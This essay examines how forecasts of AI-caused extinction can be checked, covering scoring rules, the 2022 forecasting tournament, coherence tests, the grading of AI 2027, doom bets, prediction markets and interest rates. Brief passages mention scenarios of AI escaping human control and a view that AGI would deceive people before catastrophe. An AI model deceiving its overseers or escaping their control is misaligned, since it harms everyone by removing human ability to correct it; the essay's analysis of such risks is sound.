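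The Brier score works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gave 1% to an event and another gave 0.01%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which are nearly equal, although the first thought the event a hundred times more likely. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic rule instead. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best possible score is zero. Under this rule, the two forecasters get −4.6 and −9.2. Anyone who called the event impossible gets minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset.

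### Only survivors keep score

Somebody has to be alive to apply either rule, so extinction forecasts can be graded only for periods that humanity survived. Over such a period, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, one who said 1% gets 0.0001, and one who said 0% gets 0, the best possible score, however dangerous the period was. The rule is therefore no longer proper, because a forecaster who believes 10% and cares only about the score should announce 0%.

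Survival is still evidence. Its strength is a Bayes factor, or *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability another gave. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives four years, the ratio is about 1.5 in favor of the second forecaster.

- The first gave survival a chance of 0.9⁴, or 65.6%.
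- The second gave it a chance of 0.999⁴, or 99.6%.
- The ratio is 99.6 / 65.6, or about 1.5.

An onlooker who had trusted both forecasters equally would now give about 60% credence to the second and 40% to the first. That is a small shift, given that their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of 100. The odds favoring the second forecaster would take about 29 years to reach 20 to 1.

Few people put the risk at 10% a year. A more typical forecaster might say 10% by 2100, or about 0.14% a year if the risk is spread evenly. After four years without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio favoring a 0% forecast over this one is only 1.006. The ratio is even closer to 1 if the forecaster expects most of the danger to come from later, stronger systems.

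People can check forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors, because they can observe either outcome. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could see that a forecast of 0% had been badly wrong. People can also check forecasts that use the MIT panel's thresholds for 2030, such as a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses. Later events can therefore count heavily against a p(doom) that includes such disasters, or a loss of control that people survive, but not against one that covers only extinction.

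### Where the number could come from

Events won't settle whether the number is right, so a sceptic will want to know how the forecaster got it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction from AI. They object to governments acting on such forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

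*Induction* means estimating from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but in car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

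*Deduction* means calculating from a trusted model. It works for asteroids, with some help from observation. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI don't cover loss of control. They are calculations that assume a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, which is a guess.

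That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that these judgments differ widely even after months of organised debate. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at no more than a hundredth of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't replace a method for forecasting rare risks, because a habit of overestimating them is "simply empirically undetectable". In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. F is better, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing this reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and about a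 trillion under the Brier score.

That goes too far, because the thought experiment has F and G forecast different events. Luck in which events happen then outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as people do in tournaments, most of the luck would cancel out. With the other assumptions unchanged, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Detecting gross overestimates takes even fewer. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, either the estimates were wrong or the forecaster was unlucky in a way that had about a 5% chance.

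Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the logarithmic rule pushes estimates upward is also weaker than it looks. They reason that an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of their range because the rule penalizes going too low so severely. But under a proper rule, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million does best by reporting the average, 0.5%. That is near the top of the range, but it is also the correct credence for that person. They concede in a footnote that forecasters have an incentive to report the average, and suggest that "true belief" might better mean the median.

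Their point about transfer still holds. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing, because the record is on a different kind of question. Similarly, a thousand well-judged forecasts of bank failures and volcanic eruptions might show that someone handles small probabilities well without showing anything about their judgment of AI.

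Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion is harder to accept. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The claim that restrictions will raise the risk is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than other forecasts of that risk.

### "Not even wrong"

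The most thorough philosophical version of the complaint is *Not Even Wrong*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute. Its title comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's insult for a theory that no evidence could refute. The essay starts with John Graunt, a London merchant who worked out from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the next year's registers would have shown the error. Hospital data would have done the same just as quickly for an epidemiologist who put the death rate from COVID-19 infection at 10% instead of 1%. But no such data will correct someone who raises their p(doom) from 5% to 7.5%, who only has to keep their beliefs consistent with one another.

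The essay also uses the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability. People usually raise the problem against those who define probability as a frequency, since an event that has never happened has no frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects those who treat probability as personal belief, because they have to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before giving it a probability. Extinction from AI might be a case of new technology going wrong, of a catastrophe for a species, or of a new kind of intelligence arriving. Each description suggests a different probability, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

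In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people can calculate the odds, from *uncertainty*, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. According to the essay, p(doom) users present uncertainty as risk. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, draws the same distinction in a commentary on a model in which humanity's survival depends on several layers of protection. He finds that even a person with no opinion about any layer should estimate a higher chance of doom than one might first expect, because of how the layers relate to each other. The model's structure can therefore change the estimate before any evidence is considered.

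"The case for unconditional AI catastrophe probabilities" discusses what outcome could show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong. Strictly, none could, just as neither a dry day nor a wet one would refute a 30% chance of rain. The essay accepts this, and says a superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given 17% to many other events and roughly 17% of them happened.

A ceasefire is also a one-off event, so Hájek's problem applies to it in full. A forecaster could class it with all wars, with wars between neighbours or with wars under one particular mediator. If the 17% is useful anyway, an unclear reference class doesn't make a number worthless. The objection then has to rest on the lack of feedback, and on the claim that skill at questions with feedback doesn't carry over to questions without it. That claim can be at least partly tested.

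### What a track record can lend to an untestable number

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for one-off events by pointing at people who are good at them. In the Astral Codex Ten post, he describes Samotsvety, a team that wins forecasting contests, and imagines that it gives a 17% chance to President Biden's impeachment. He lists what makes 17% better than a random number:

- events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time;
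- prediction markets and other good forecasters would independently land close by;
- the figure rises and falls with the news by amounts that most people find reasonable;
- an oil trader who used it would make more money than one who used another number.

If someone still denies that this is a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way.

The argument succeeds for impeachment. For extinction from AI, the first property is unknown, and the second is absent because careful forecasters differ a hundredfold. The third holds in part. The median in the AI Impacts survey rose from 5% to 10% after 2023, but nobody can say whether the news justified a doubling. Nobody can yet name a person who made better decisions by using one p(doom) instead of another, either. Alexander himself says that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than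 those about politics. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that a rough heuristic then shouldn't be used in serious cost-benefit calculations.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that a repeat of the 2022 tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman thinks this is an advantage, because updated numbers show how people's assessment of a risk is changing. She worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament.

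Her example is a question that Metaculus opened on 11 December 2021, asking whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023.

| Date | Metaculus forecast | What people were reading and hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | 34% | *Foreign Policy*: Moscow "probably won't" |
| 28 January 2022 | 45% | President Biden: a "distinct possibility" |
| 11 February 2022 | 70% | Al Jazeera, two days earlier: Russia will not invade |
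| 24 February 2022 | – | Russia invades |

The Brier scores for the three forecasts are 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. Readers of the news could hardly have combined those articles into anything as useful. But this is a single, well-chosen success, and we know it was a success only because the invasion happened. If the forecast had climbed to 70% and the troops had gone home, the same chart might have illustrated a panic. Nobody will be able to tell whether a rising p(doom) reflects good forecasting or panic.

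Hickman's second suggestion is more promising. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, perhaps we should trust them less when they call AI hype. We could use short-run forecasts to judge whose long-run estimates deserve attention. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed that Samotsvety and Metaculus both have strong recent records and both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader warned that such a small sample proves little; the tournament offers a larger one.

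### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or related subjects. They forecast dozens of events over periods from two years to nearly eighty, wrote out their reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

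Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event, if AI causes it | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
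| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The first row of forecasts shows that the evidence will be lopsided even for a catastrophe with survivors. If none happens by the end of 2030, the likelihood ratio will be 99.99 / 99.65, or 1.003, in favour of the superforecasters. If one happens, it will be 35 in favour of the experts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people, so for the later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster also predicts the other forecasters' answers, and earns more for predicting them well. In Karger and colleagues' design, the organiser splits elite forecasters into separate teams, each team predicts the other's median, and feedback arrives within days. The hope is that the surest way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the best answer yourself.

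Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring, which rewards predicting other forecasters' estimates, gave lower probabilities. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. For experts the medians were 0.24% and 3%, though the top fifth was only five people. These results give sceptics little support, because someone can score well by knowing what other forecasters think without knowing what AI will do. Superforecasters beat experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community whose members talk to one another a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once an organiser has published the medians, future participants can score well by copying them.

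Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing result is less likely. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If that explanation is right, the lack of a check against events also affects the numbers people give.

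By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the institute graded the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, respectively.

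| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone gives a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7, in the experts' favour. It is stronger evidence about these two groups than four uneventful years would be about the two forecasters who disagreed a hundredfold. But it is evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, which is only part of a view about extinction.

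The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost US$4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected US$3.50, but it cost US$7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual participant was less accurate than a formula that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend.

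The institute then compared how accurately each person had forecast 2024 with their estimates of long-run risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This counts against Hickman's suggestion, but the test was weak. It had only 38 questions, some of them on subjects far from AI, such as the price of hydrogen. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

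The result also weakens the argument for low numbers that relies on trusting superforecasters over experts. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who takes these estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', and Robins gave a superforecaster median 60% of the weight in his 17.42% estimate. On the questions settled so far, superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate on AI.

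### Checking the numbers against one another

Extinction estimates can be checked without waiting for events, by testing whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, it is inconsistent to think war within three years is less likely than war in the first of those years. Karger and colleagues recommended such coherence checks in 2022 for situations like this, where feedback on accuracy is hard to get and even careful people make erratic judgments about tiny probabilities.

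Hickman unintentionally gives a better example in her essay. She imagines two people who disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The optimist puts it at one in a million and the pessimist at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The optimist gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs to 10.2%.

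The optimist's three numbers can't all be right. Write C for the catastrophe and A for the attack. Futures with both are only some of the futures with a catastrophe, so:

P(C) ≥ P(A) × P(C | A) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

Multiplying the 1% chance of an attack by the optimist's one in a thousand after an attack gives one in 100,000, ten times the one in a million that the optimist started with. With that starting point and a 1% chance of an attack, the figure after the attack can be at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. Hickman's footnote to the passage doesn't correct this and only cites a report on disagreement about AI risk. She calls the optimist's move "a 10x update", but going from one in a million to one in a thousand is a thousandfold increase. A tenfold update would end at one in 100,000, which is coherent, so this is probably a slip.

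A pessimist who gives an attack an 80% chance, and who would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 10.2% if it came, is consistent as long as they would lower the estimate to 9.2% if it didn't, because 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%. A critic could ask whether they would really lower it that much after a decade without an attack.

The same test can be applied to real forecasts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for their estimates assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Among 78 superforecasters, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% unconditionally and 1% given AGI by 2070. Someone who gives both estimates must put the probability of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, since anything higher would push the unconditional estimate above 0.225%. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%, so their limit is one third. Group medians can break this limit even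 when every member's estimates respect it, which is a reason to apply the test to individuals.

In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, equivalent to a drop from 5% to one in 20 million. An employee of the institute, speaking personally in the comments on its announcement, thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less than the public. A commenter replied that this left open how much less, and that even a thousandfold effect on superforecasters would matter enormously. Until someone runs the experiment on experts, there is good reason to ask for a risk estimate in both forms and see whether the answers match.

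Coherence rules out only certain combinations of probabilities, so the Cosmos Institute essay is right that a person at 95% and a person at 50% can both be consistent. To be consistent, however, the optimist in Hickman's example must raise their starting figure at least tenfold, think the attack much less likely, or admit that it would alarm them less than they said. Nobody could have found the inconsistency if the optimist had given only the probability for after the attack, without the unconditional one.

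### Whether conditional forecasts and scenarios check better

Conditional probabilities are in one respect harder to test than unconditional ones, though critics who prefer them sometimes imply the opposite. The person who put the risk at 1% with a treaty halting the training of larger models and at 11% without one made two estimates, and events can test only the one whose condition is met. An unconditional forecast can be tested whether or not there is a treaty. Either kind of extinction forecast can be tested only if people survive. Conditional forecasts are much more useful when both the condition and the outcome are near and easy to observe, as in a forecast of losses from cyberattacks in the year after a company releases a certain kind of model.

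Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see forecasts of milestones, because people who predict several of these well have shown relevant skill. They warn that a milestone's definition can make the forecast uninformative. A Metaculus forecast put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveal little about AI's effects on the world.

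Scenarios can contain dated milestones too. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. They concluded that progress overall was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

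| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | US$18 billion | About US$20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches US$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Few p(doom) estimates have received feedback this specific, and the authors used it to revise their timeline. At 65% of the original speed, the climb to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

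They still had plenty of discretion in the grading. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They rejected this because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central. The length of coding task that AI can complete was on pace (1.04) against their model's central curve, but behind (0.66) against the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. They marked AI's contribution to research as behind schedule mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of where it stood in early 2025. They told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. Another reader asked how they could judge the leading company's margin over its rivals without saying which company was leading.

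Someone other than the forecaster can do the grading instead. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. It also lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standards later.

Scenarios with dates are easier to check than a bare p(doom), at least in their early chapters, because people can compare the predicted pace of AI progress and the events along the way with what happens. *AI 2027* could be right about revenue, benchmarks and the race between companies but wrong about whether AI escapes human control, or the reverse. Since a scenario usually has no probability attached, readers can't tell from a miss how confident its authors were.

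A forecaster can get some of the same benefit by tying the number to milestones in advance. Suppose someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% gives a 25% chance that AI will run a large research project without human help by the end of 2028, and says this would raise their figure to 16%. To be consistent, they must lower it to 8% if it doesn't happen, because 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 8% = 10%. At the end of 2028, anyone can check whether the project took place and whether the forecaster changed the figure as promised. If it is still 10%, the forecaster should explain why.

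## Betting on catastrophe

A pessimist who won a bet on extinction would be dead, so the two sides can agree that the pessimist gets the money first and repays it if the world survives. This makes a bet more useful here than a scoring rule, and a few people have made one, with sums from $100 to €10,000. Such a bet depends on an unconditional probability, the total chance that the world doesn't survive, because the pessimist has to repay whether it survives through a treaty, good engineering or luck.

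### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan finds the fear of AI-driven extinction fanciful, and in January 2017 he paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 to bet against it. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AGI they control, because the bet concerns AI that no human controls.

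Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made two similar bets. The first was with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had become sceptical about spending money to reduce existential risk. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, as he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (2024). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, plus US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028. The second is with Caplan, who describes it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

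### The break-even probability

Suppose the pessimist receives X now and must repay Y, in today's money, after T years. Let r be the real (after-inflation) interest rate and p the pessimist's probability that the world ends before repayment is due.

1. A repayment of Y in T years costs Y / (1 + r)^T in today's money.
2. The pessimist has to make it only if the world survives, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^T.
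3. The bet breaks even when this equals X, which gives p = 1 − (X/Y) × (1 + r)^T.

For the 2017 bet at 2% interest, 1.02^13 is 1.294 and half of that is 0.647, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.647, or about 35%. Anyone whose p is higher than the break-even probability expects to gain.

| Bet | Paid now | Repaid if the world survives | Years | Break-even at 0% | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
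| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | about 3.6 | 50% | 46% | 40% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the break-even probability for the 2017 bet falls to zero, because $100 invested at that rate would grow to $200 by 2030. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Colbourn's two bets have much worse terms for the pessimist, because doubling the money in under four years means paying about 21% a year on top of inflation.

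Caplan argues that people worried about AI should find the 2026 terms more attractive than the 2017 ones, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected. But for the bet to be worth taking, a pessimist must now see at least a 40% chance of catastrophe in under four years, whereas Yudkowsky needed somewhere between 6% and 35% over thirteen years. Someone who gives AI a 90% chance of killing everyone by 2100, but only 20% by 2030, should decline the bet.

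### What an accepted bet reveals

At best, a bet shows that one person's probability is above a certain level and the other's is below it. Grilo puts the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. He assumed his money would otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, so he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment, and he expected 90%. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone by the end of 2027, but trusted Colbourn completely to repay otherwise, could have taken Grilo's side of the bet.

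Colbourn had told Grilo that AGI was up to five years away and that doom was about 90% likely if it arrived. Because the 90% is conditional on AGI arriving, it isn't enough to decide whether to take the bet. Colbourn needed his total probability of extinction by the end of 2027. Grilo reports that Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, which implies a probability slightly less than 50%. At that probability, the bet gives Colbourn a small expected loss if he ignores interest and a small expected gain if he discounts the repayment at 5%.

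Even this reading assumes that Colbourn had no cheaper way to borrow. In a comment on Caplan's original announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Zach Stein-Perlman made the same point to Colbourn, arguing that he could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Extinction would cancel either debt, so a pessimist should take the cheaper one, however likely they think doom is. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year and tied up collateral. So the bet may partly reflect his trouble getting credit.

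The optimist also has to worry that the pessimist will default. A pessimist who expects to die has little reason to keep money ready for repayment, and may grow more desperate to spend it if the danger seems to rise. Colbourn considered pledging his house, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said he valued more than the stakes.

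Some bettors also had motives other than winning money. Colbourn said that his major motive was to show he was serious, and one commenter complained that people who accept bad odds for attention make bets less useful as evidence of belief. Yudkowsky's bet began more or less as a joke. He had lost two bets in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. So he asked to bet on the end of the world in the hope that Caplan's luck would save it, and he warned readers not to treat this as a strong statement of his views. The stakes were also small enough, at $100 over thirteen years, that someone could take the bet without any particular belief about the outcome.

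### Is the money any use before the end?

Simon Lermen, who has written about these challenges to bet on doom, thinks the prepaid version gives neither side a coherent reason to bet. If doom comes, the pessimist will have had only a short time to spend the money, and little use for it. If it doesn't, the optimist has no reason to think the pessimist saved any of it. A pessimist who does save the repayment gets nothing from the deal. If Colbourn received €10,000 and locked away €20,000, he would have €10,000 less to spend until the bet ended.

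One reader replied that the pessimist could repay a year after the deadline, and so could spend everything beforehand and earn the money back if the world survived. That would work for someone with a salary and a modest stake. Colbourn instead argues that money given to PauseAI now does far more good than twice as much in 2028. But on that view he gains from the deal even if he is certain the world will survive, so his acceptance is better evidence of his opinion of PauseAI than of his p(doom).

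Lermen proposes that pessimists bet on protective policies instead. They could buy contracts that pay out if the United States passes a moratorium on data centres before 2030, or if it signs a meaningful agreement on advanced AI with China. These contracts would pay out in futures where pessimists expect to live longer and have more use for money, so they can pay slightly more than other traders would. The person on the other side only has to disagree with them about whether the policy will pass.

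The LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* shows how much more. Write E for the policy and X for extinction before the contract pays. If money is worthless to the trader after extinction, the most they should pay for a $1 contract is:

P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

A person who gives a treaty a 10% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 1% with it and 11% without it (10% overall), should pay up to 0.10 × 0.99 / 0.90 = $0.11 for a $1 contract on the treaty. That is only a cent more than if they ignored extinction. It also assumes that all the danger comes before the contract pays, but many of the longest contracts on the big markets expire within a year. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would disrupt the supply of AI chips. Allowing for extinction raises the fair price of that contract from 9 cents to 9.27 cents.

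Lermen's proposal might therefore suit a pessimist who wants to make money, but it would tell other people almost nothing about their p(doom). Anyone who saw the pessimist pay 11 cents would assume they gave the treaty an 11% chance.

Readers found other problems. A $100 bet that a moratorium will pass also offers $100 to anyone who can block it. If good policy leads to safe superintelligence and abundance, the winnings might buy little that the winner doesn't already have. And a pessimist who wants money to reduce the risk would value it most when a policy has only just passed or failed, because more work could matter then, so it isn't obvious which side they should take. Other readers rejected the whole challenge, pointing out that people who feared nuclear war weren't hypocrites for leaving their finances alone.

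### Borrowing and selling short

Caplan says that AI doomers who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. The logic is sound in extreme cases. If you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and you can borrow $10 at no interest, you expect to repay only $5, so borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

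At more typical levels of worry, the effect almost disappears. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.14% a year, justifies paying only about 0.14 percentage points more for a loan, which is too small a difference to make a sensible saver borrow recklessly at any bank's rates. Caplan's charge is a strong objection only to people who think the world may well end within a few years.

Even people who expect catastrophe have reasons not to borrow heavily. Lenders want income or collateral, which limits how much anyone can borrow. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% must also expect a 50% chance of living with the debt for decades. Some still borrow a little. A commenter named Carl on the Effective Altruism Forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* says he knows many investors who expect transformative AI soon and find cheap 30-year mortgages more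 attractive because of it. Others show their concern by changing jobs, including one person who took a six-figure pay cut to work on AI risk.

In a related challenge, the economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) why pessimists don't short the market, which would let them profit if prices fell. They could collect as signs of trouble appeared and give the money away before the end. Many told him at a conference that the end would come as a complete surprise, because AGI would deceive people. Cowen points out that this implies events along the way won't frighten investors even a little.

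Challenging people to bet on their predictions is fair if they expect a gradual slide into disaster. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay written in frustration at such challenges, concedes that a slow catastrophe would probably hurt AI companies too, so a pessimist could bet against them. But a short seller also has to get the timing right. Someone who bet against AI companies in 2023 because they expected doom in 2035 could have run out of money long before the shares fell.

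### Why extinction markets give the wrong price

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and traders treat the price as a probability. This fails for extinction because a "Yes" contract pays only if nobody is left to collect, while "No" pays whenever anyone survives. Even a trader who believes extinction is 90% likely has no reason to buy "Yes" at any price. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests this is probably a large part of why the big real-money sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, don't offer such markets.

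The price of "Yes" needn't fall to zero, however, because "No" buyers have to tie up their money. Suppose a market on extinction by 2100 pays no interest on stakes, and bonds pay 2% a year after inflation. A "No" contract that pays $1 has to cost less than about 23 cents to beat bonds over 74 years, since 1 / 1.02^74 is about 0.23. "Yes" could therefore trade at any price up to about 77 cents without giving traders a reason to correct it. In a market that closes after one year, the limit is about 2 cents. Both limits depend on the interest rate and the closing date, not on the risk of extinction.

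Markets that take years to resolve have part of the same problem, even when they are about disasters that people would survive. *Prediction markets are somewhat overrated within EA* gives the example of a pandemic that kills more than a million people before 2030. It matters a great deal whether the chance is 5% or 0.05%, but a trader who thinks 5% is far too high would have to tie up money for years to earn very little by betting against it.

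Play-money sites host extinction markets. A commenter on *AI doom markets*, a LessWrong post that links to several, points out that traders can't benefit from a "Yes" outcome, so the markets work as polls in which people with more play money get more votes. The post also links to markets where traders can profit from either outcome, such as one on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* offers another set of markets, meant to show how the risk of death from AI rises over time, with much less of the bias that arises when traders can't benefit from "Yes".

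### What interest rates might say

A much larger market may already contain an opinion about AI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world, whether for good or ill. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and people who expect to be rich have less reason to. If they save less, borrowers have to pay more. The simplest version of the theory is the *Ramsey rule*:

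r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ covers impatience and the risk of death, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which some researchers think AI could bring, gives 31%.

Actual rates were much lower. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues put a well-known forecast of AI timelines into a slightly fuller model and assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would kill everyone. The model gave a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. An even chance of transformative AI within ten years would have added 6.5 percentage points. They concluded that either markets were badly wrong or transformative AI was probably not coming soon.

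This is evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, but very weak evidence about whether it will be catastrophic. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that such AI kills everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The effect of a typical p(doom) would also be too small to detect in the data. A 10% risk by 2100 adds about 0.14 points to ρ, while the 30-year rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, a rise that Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

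The effect on interest rates also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Expecting extinction should raise rates, but expecting a disaster that people would survive may lower them, because people save more to prepare for it. A p(doom) that combines the two has no clear effect on rates.

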